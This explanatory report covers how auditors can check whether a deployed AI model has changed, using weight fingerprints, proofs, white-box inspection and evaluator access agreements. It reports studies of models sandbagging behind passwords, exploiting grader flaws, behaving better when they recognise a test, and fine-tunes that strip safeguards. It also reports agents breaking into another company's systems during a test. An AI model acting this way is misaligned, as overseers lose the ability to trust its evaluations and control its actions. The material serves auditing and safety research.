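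The altered system prompts that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in 2025 would not have changed a fingerprint of the weights. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, who developed a verification protocol called CommitLLM, list three things a customer can't currently check: whether the provider used the stated weights, whether it altered how the model picks its tokens, and whether it edited the answer afterwards. A fingerprint of the weights can verify only the first, and only if there is a way to link the fingerprint to the answer.

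The provider can include more than the weights in the fingerprint. Song's version also covers the hidden prompts, the number formats and the rule for choosing tokens. A separate record links each turn of a conversation to the one before. Notes saved from earlier conversations need similar treatment.

A fingerprint that covers more also triggers more alarms. A system prompt that contains today's date changes every day, so to avoid a daily alarm the provider would have to commit to a template and prove that it had only filled in the date. Even a wider fingerprint would miss some influences on the model. Song's proof can show that the model received a certain web page from a search tool, but not that the page was accurate.

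### Detecting a change and understanding it

If a model is supposed to stay fixed, a fingerprint tied to every answer would be enough to show that its weights haven't changed. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a provider could prove how a model with a certain hash performed in an evaluation, and later prove that an answer came from weights with the same hash.

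The detection floor in Theorem 13.3 applies only to comparisons of outputs, so it doesn't limit a method that identifies the weights directly. Nagaraj's result on secure hardware contradicts his broader claim about all disclosure regimes. Under three assumptions, he proves that any answer from weights the hardware hasn't recorded is detectable, however small the change. The broader claim is right only if one of those assumptions fails, or if it refers to a change's effects rather than its existence.

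A hash contains no information about those effects. Even the smallest change to one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. Converting the weights to a lower precision also changes it, as does moving them in the harmless directions that leave every output the same. A provider that serves both 16-bit and 8-bit copies of a model would need approval for two fingerprints.

If a model keeps learning, its fingerprint changes with every update. If it were updated as often as Cursor updates Composer, an auditor would receive about 1,750 new hashes a year. These could still expose an undeclared change, even one made alongside a declared update, because the attested hash would be missing from the operator's list of versions. If someone reported a harmful answer, the signature would identify the version responsible, and investigators could examine it if the operator had kept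 a copy. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, storing a year's versions would take about 3.5 million gigabytes, or far less if only an adapter had changed.

The operator could also prove where each new version came from. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that link the fingerprint of the updated weights to a declared training procedure and a fixed set of data, without revealing the weights or the data. Such proofs are slow for a product that retrains every few hours. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to a model's weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about a day and a half, unless the operator spread the work over many machines. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the calculations that the method covers took another 131 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens. A Composer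 update draws on billions of tokens, and proving the calculations for one billion would take about eight years on the same equipment, so an auditor could check only a small sample of the training.

Even a complete proof of training would not show what the model had learned. In the experiments on hidden signals, training on number sequences that looked harmless was enough to make one model misaligned. A proof of that training would confirm only that the operator had used the sequences it declared.

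Proofs can also cover properties of the new weights. Nagaraj suggests proving that each update moved the weights closer to an approved region. An auditor would learn more from such a proof than from a hash, but it relies on the distance between sets of weights, which he rejects as the main measure of change.

In his companion paper on models that learn together, Nagaraj describes a worse problem with a related proposal, in which the operator would regularly prove that the current weights met a condition for stability. Once the system's fixed settings were in the stable range, his equations satisfied the condition for any weights, and by a wider margin as the weights grew out of control. The auditor would therefore have learned nothing about the weights from a valid proof. Nagaraj now recommends proving once, for each configuration, that the settings are in the stable range. A proof about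 a language model's weights would raise the same difficulty, because the auditor would first have to know which properties of the weights lead to harmful behaviour.

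## What does inspecting the weights reveal, and what does it miss?

A trusted fingerprint shows that the weights have changed, but an auditor must examine the model itself to learn what the change does. With white-box access, an inspector can run the approved and current versions side by side, read their activations and train copies of them. In the two-weight model described earlier, the second weight rose from 0 to 5, but the auditor's only canary gave the same answer as before. An inspector who subtracts the old weights from the new ones gets (0, 5) and can see that the model now responds to an input it used to ignore.

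For a large language model, the same subtraction gives billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to identify a behaviour directly from them, so inspectors have to use less direct methods. Researchers have tested many of these on models with planted faults. White-box tools sometimes reveal what ordinary questioning misses, but more elaborate questioning has often done better than those tools.

### The case for white-box audits

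Casper and colleagues made the first full case for inspecting a model's weights in 2024. They pointed out that asking a model a finite number of questions can reveal faults but can't rule them out. An inspector who understood how the model computes its answers could predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. Nobody understood a large model that well, but they described several methods that would let an inspector learn more than questions alone would.

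Gradients help an inspector find revealing inputs without guessing. In the two-weight model, the new version's score for "yes" exceeds the old one's by 5x₂. The gradient of this gap with respect to the two inputs is (0, 5), so raising x₂ widens the gap and changing the other input has no effect. Language models are harder to search because their inputs are tokens, which can't change gradually. Search programs use gradients to pick promising token substitutions, then test them. Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models, which produced prompts that also worked on the closed ones. An inspector can also avoid the problem with tokens by altering the activations directly, but this may create a state that no real prompt would produce.

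A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. It usually computes

score = v · a + b

where a is the list of activations, v is a direction and b is a constant. To build a probe for dishonesty, for example, a researcher can average the activations on honest answers, average them on dishonest ones, and use the difference as v. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answer.

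Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of new training examples can largely undo that training. An inspector can therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples to check whether a harmful ability remains.

The last method is to trace a fault to the training data. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If a model keeps learning while in use, an inspector with dated records could compare the versions from before and after a fault appeared, then read the data used in the update between them.

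### Games with human inspectors

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues held one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective. Some of the evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. But the game included no models without a planted fault, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported a fault in one.

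*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) corrected this. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute and two partners ran a game in which a red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd, harmless behaviors designed to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

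In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

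The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also reacted to odd behavior in models that weren't sandbagging, and the blue team couldn't tell which warnings to trust. Training was more useful, since a single correct worked example from the test in question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. Examples from other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

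Innocent models sometimes improved after the same training, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an inspector who only wants to know what a model can do, since the score after training shows that whether or not the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it for detection. They also warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. The game involved one blue team and five models, so its scores are a rough indication at best.

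### White-box tools against better questions

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit many times. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tools.

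With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with the tool that had the model under investigation continue raw text, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that had it continue an answer somebody else had begun. The researchers class these tools as black-box because none of them uses weights or activations. But an ordinary chat product doesn't offer these ways of querying the model, so an outside auditor might have to negotiate for them too.

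The five white-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The worst was honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations as it writes. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

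Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of good evidence. On a model trained to cheat at programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. When it did follow up such evidence, the tool could make a large difference. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. A more capable agent or a human expert might get more out of the white-box tools, so these figures may understate what inspection can achieve.

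Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when a white-box tool adds information beyond a model's own explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third learned only the decisions. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

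| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

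The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words they correspond to. Neither it nor the sparse autoencoder reliably helped. Gradient methods helped in all three cases, but when the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better. All the methods did poorly on the most complicated rules. When the decision depended on four facts, the agent scored no higher than 61% with any tool, compared with about 50% for guessing.

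Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the inspector already has. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. A tool can therefore report many true things about a model's activations and still be useless for predicting its behaviour.

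This seems to be what happened with the logit lens. Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave the facts in the car-buying task. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in these scores depended on which fact was being scored, and about 2% on whether the model used that fact in its decision. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Gradients measure how the decision would respond to a change in the input, while the logit lens mostly picked up what the model had read.

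### How realistic are the planted faults?

All these experiments rely on artificial faults, and the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily an inspector can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They gave both versions the same texts, unrelated to that subject, and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it writes can make the hidden subject appear in its answers. An AI agent with this evidence identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only ask the model questions. But the method worked less well when the researchers mixed unrelated examples into the training data.

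Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether white-box tools can find a planted behavior. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk they used up to seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. The success of the four tools they tried varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the model, and no method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data instead of adding them in a separate round at the end. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by training on another model's answers.

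An update trained on live use probably resembles mixed training more than narrow training. Cursor's training data for Composer covered everything its users were doing, and the habit of issuing broken commands developed along with many useful changes. An average difference in activations would reflect all of these changes, so one bad habit might not stand out.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training a model to have a fault can also damage its general abilities, and that this damage can affect how well the tools work. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, which largely repaired their conversation and reasoning. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the test models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*, though Wang and colleagues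 stress that they found only a correlation.

They also built 163 models with a planted medical bias, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent investigate them. Three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias when they reasoned step by step. Comparing activations on unrelated text would have revealed almost nothing about these biases. At most about 1% of the words they decoded from the activation differences related to the bias, compared with roughly a quarter for some models trained on false facts about baking. A bias that appears only with certain patients may barely affect how the model processes other text.

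### Adding the training data

An inspector who can read the training data may not have to rely on the model alone to find a fault. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading their own examples, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could catch such customers before the fine-tuned model went into use. The test included eight harmful fine-tunes, whose individual training examples all passed a content filter, and five harmless ones. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, but had no access to weights or activations. It gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

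The researchers audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for 260 audits per set and more than 1,400 in total.

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a safety test that the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% |
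| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questions alone were nearly useless because many of the models misbehaved only on particular prompts. The data gave the agent clues about which prompts to try, and the adapted safety test let it try them on a large scale. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it find a harmful 1% hidden among ordinary examples. This would be important for a product like Composer, whose updates draw on more text than anyone could read.

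The best detection rate, 56.2%, is fragile because it allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. If the agent had to avoid that one, its detection rate with all the tools would fall to 6.2%. The smaller set of tools that caught 45.3% without any false alarms may be the better choice. Combining ten audits into one verdict also helped, catching 49.4% without a false alarm using only the data and questions.

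Even a false alarm rate of 1% could be too high for a large provider. Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tunes and 100 of them are harmful. An agent that matched the experiment's best result would catch 56 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. Some false alarms in the experiment had a basis. For example, harmless training in Kashmiri had made one model slightly less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

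The agent did worst on a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model. The sequences look harmless and give little idea of what to ask. Egler and colleagues expect that probes and comparisons of activations would improve the results, but they didn't test this.

### Models that recognise a test

Questions are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this now makes internal access necessary. The written reasoning of several recent models has included remarks that they might be in a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed such remarks, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted similar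 ones.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the full written reasoning, the activations and permission to fine-tune. It also wants developers who suppress test recognition in their own evaluations to let outsiders do the same.

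Apollo tests models for the leading AI companies and would benefit from the access it recommends, but its basic point is sound. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The figures support some of the recommendations better than others. The o3 experiment required reading and editing the model's reasoning, which a company could allow without revealing weights or activations. The 6.5% figure comes from a detection method, and there is no independent record of how often the model had really recognised a test.

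The benchmarks also give some reason for caution about the proposed remedy. In *AuditBench*, questioning worked better than white-box tools, and honesty steering produced false confessions. Suppressing test recognition is a similar intervention, so it too might cause behaviour that the unaltered model wouldn't show. But none of these benchmarks tested white-box tools on models that behaved well because they recognised a test, so the results don't refute Apollo's argument.

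Test recognition is less of a problem for an auditor who only wants to detect whether a model has changed. Log-probability tracking, for example, doesn't require the model to behave naturally.

### Why an inspection is never complete

In the two-weight model, an inspector can calculate the largest effect a weight change could have, because the score for "yes" can't move by more than the size of the change multiplied by the size of the input. A language model has many layers, and each can enlarge the differences it receives from the one before. If each of 50 layers could at most double a difference, multiplying those limits would guarantee only that the final difference is no more than 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times the original. The real effect is usually far smaller, but this calculation can't show that for every prompt. No current method can derive everything a large model will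 do from its weights.

Inspecting the weights can reveal smaller effects of a change, but it can still miss some. An inspector can run both versions of the model on the same machine, without the fluctuations of a live service, and search for prompts on which they differ. This search can find effects that a fixed set of canary prompts would miss. If it finds nothing, the change may be harmless, or the search may have missed the prompts that matter.

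The results also depend on assumptions about who changed the model. Comparing two versions works only if the earlier one is a sound baseline. Egler and colleagues assume that it is, and that the agent sees the data used in training. These assumptions are reasonable for a provider checking its customers, but less so for an outsider checking the provider. Accidental faults may be easier to find because nobody has tried to hide them. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the models they deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that learn to do so by accident. For some simple kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that someone who controls training could plant behaviour that no practical inspection would find.

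## What does it cost to let inspectors in, and who allows it?

An inspector can examine a model's weights only if the operator agrees or a law compels it. Outside auditors often have neither the operator's consent nor the legal power. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) makes this point in reply to Casper and colleagues' case for white-box audits, calling black-box access "more a constraint than a choice" for an auditor of somebody else's system. Companies have reasons to refuse anything beyond black-box access, since an inspector could leak the weights or pass trade secrets to a rival, and a proper inspection takes a lot of skilled people's time.

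### How much access should be the default?

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and that further access should depend on what the audit has to establish. They compare four things a company could open to auditors: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. The same data can produce many different models, depending on choices made during training, and so can the same procedure or structure. Only access to the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use.

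Audits start with black-box access, the weakest form, because it exposes the least. The more auditors see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the product. Black-box tests also work across model architectures, cost less, and require less technical skill.

They go too far in saying that the results of black-box tests are "guaranteed to be faithful" to an AI system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters could misreport their preferences during an audit. Godinot and colleagues showed how a provider could swap the model after an audit, and some recent models behave differently when they recognise a test.

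Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough. It doesn't show what the developers intended, which US law often considers in deciding who is to blame. They also give an example of a fault that was visible in the training procedure. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave a reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a like. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it much earlier.

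Cen and Alur decide how much access an audit needs by treating it as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the company complies with the law, and works out what evidence would overturn it at an acceptable error rate. For a small, lasting change to the model, the outcome depends on the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model is unchanged, the company passes as long as the change is below the detection floor. If the company has to prove that its weights are unchanged, it needs at least a trusted fingerprint. Someone who accepts this method could therefore still demand much more than black-box access.

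Apollo Research proposes the opposite default. It wants evaluators to assume that models' recognition of tests always affects black-box results. Outside evaluators would get every kind of access that the company's own evaluators used, unless the company could show that the outsiders didn't need it. Both sides allow exceptions, so they disagree mainly about who has to justify one.

Le Merrer and Tredan see drawbacks in moving towards white-box access. Inspectors have to tailor such an audit to each model, which gets expensive when companies change their systems quickly. The company could also falsify any information the auditor accepts from it. They cite a result showing that a platform could hand over a doctored data sample that passed a fairness test and was indistinguishable from an honest one. They recommend that auditors assume as little as possible about the model and use legal procedures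 to check the rest, for instance by getting access to data on a company's servers.

### Stolen weights and trade secrets

A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A company can't recall a stolen copy, and whoever holds it can fine-tune away the safeguards. The obvious remedy is to leave the weights where they are and bring the inspector to them, as in Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access. Apollo Research also expects sensitive evaluations to run in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

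An inspector could also work remotely, by sending the company a program to run on the weights and receiving only the results. The company might run the program on a different model, so the inspector would need secure hardware to attest which model was used. That hardware could also hide the inspector's tests from the company. Known physical attacks on it would threaten the secrecy of the tests more than the secrecy of the weights, because the company already has the weights.

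In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine on site how it monitors its own AI agents. Soni and Mehraj describe the terms in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that "never left the premises". The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff.

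The researchers found several vulnerabilities, so the supervision evidently still allowed useful work. But they had to accept strict limits on publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose any redactions. The trial also involved monitoring software, so it provides little evidence of how well the same precautions would protect weights.

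Locked-down devices don't protect trade secrets that an inspector can remember. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and an inspector needs to know about it to trace a fault. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that evaluators will take what they learn to competitors. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

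Testing away from the company's premises also carries the risk that a model will act outside the intended boundaries. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found such incidents in their cybersecurity tests. These tests sometimes run with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. On-site testing would put the company's own controls around the model, but these can fail too. In July, agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

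### Customers' data

Privacy is harder to protect when a model learns from its users, because the training data an inspector needs are the users' own sessions. To trace a fault in Cursor's Composer, for example, an inspector might have to read code that programmers wrote for their employers. Cen and Alur note that EU regulators may use personal data only as far as necessary and proportionate, and that the EU's Digital Services Act requires professional secrecy in audits of large online platforms.

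These rules limit what an auditor may do with the data but don't stop the auditor from seeing private material. Egler and colleagues' experiment with AI agents suggests a way to prevent that. A program could read the data on the company's machines and give the auditor only a summary, although the summary might repeat private details or leave out important examples.

### Time, computing power and skilled people

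Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At Composer's pace of about 1,750 versions a year, the same effort per version would take 84,000 hours a year, or about 47 full-time inspectors.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too much material to analyse it all themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site and eventually six. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators.

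Computing power can also be a constraint. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to see how dangerous somebody could make them. Repeating this would have required a lot of computing power, so the company invited outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process, but the assessors had to rely on the records OpenAI gave them.

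The same few organisations do much of the external auditing. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on pre-release tests. A rule against inspectors working inside two companies at once would protect trade secrets, but METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Inspectors who depend on the company

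According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators are in a weak position because no uniform rules govern their dealings with the companies they assess. Even evaluators who take no money from a company depend on it for future access.

Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with those companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators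 that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership healthy.

Separate funding removes part of the problem. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment for its work inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must still approve the staff and can turn down requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

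Other industries have gone further in regulating auditors. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and in the United States a public board oversees the accountants who audit companies' finances. AI evaluators have a standard for minimum working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the terms it worked under.

At least one case suggests that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material from Anthropic to assess the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

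### What the law allows

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to look inside a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate such a model to check the provider's compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

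The article doesn't mention weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them, but a provider could dispute that. The power doesn't depend on prior approval, so the Commission could evaluate a model that had changed since its release, provided it had grounds to look. The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026, so there has been little time to test how far they reach.

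The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators than for outside ones. Apollo Research notes that "adequate access" for internal evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate, and it wants the Commission to issue guidelines on what access outside evaluators should get. The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, but this requirement doesn't apply yet.

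American law relies more on periodic audits and public reports. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, usually from records of past decisions, and doesn't need the weights. Cen and Alur observe that the rules don't specify how the auditor should access the algorithm. A tool that changed a month after its audit could stay in use for eleven months before the next one.

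Illinois's SB 315 also uses a yearly cycle, with audits starting in 2028, so nobody has carried one out yet. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. That covers some changes after release, but the developer decides which changes are substantial, and the law gives outsiders no right to the weights. California's privacy law states that its section on risk assessments doesn't require a business to divulge trade secrets.

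A lawsuit can also force a company to produce internal evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general called a pattern of "loss of control".

### The promises of September 2026

The most extensive access so far has come from voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at his company. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary,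 and an auditor could do this work without inspecting the weights or checking whether a released model had changed.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

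On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

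Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows how close each arrangement comes to inspecting a changing model.

| Evaluator | Access inside the model | Stage it covers |
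|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools similar to those of internal risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Can run saved versions from one training run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and saved versions from training, with relevant training data | Training, evaluation and internal use |
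| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Training runs |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and their raw written reasoning | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Only Goodfire's assignment clearly involves white-box analysis. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. METR's position at Anthropic might include similar analysis, since Anthropic's staff have studied and altered its models' activations. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only internal tools and systems, and doesn't say whether METR can work directly with the weights.

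Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, but OpenAI must be involved before they can have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

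OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The terms improve on the summer trial in one respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report.

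By December 2026 these projects had barely started. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin early that month, and Apollo Research's four months would last until at least the middle of March. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An inspector would need access to successive saved versions to study a gradual change, but none of the four assignments includes checking whether the model customers use is still the one OpenAI tested before release.

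## Which changes can be ruled out by design?

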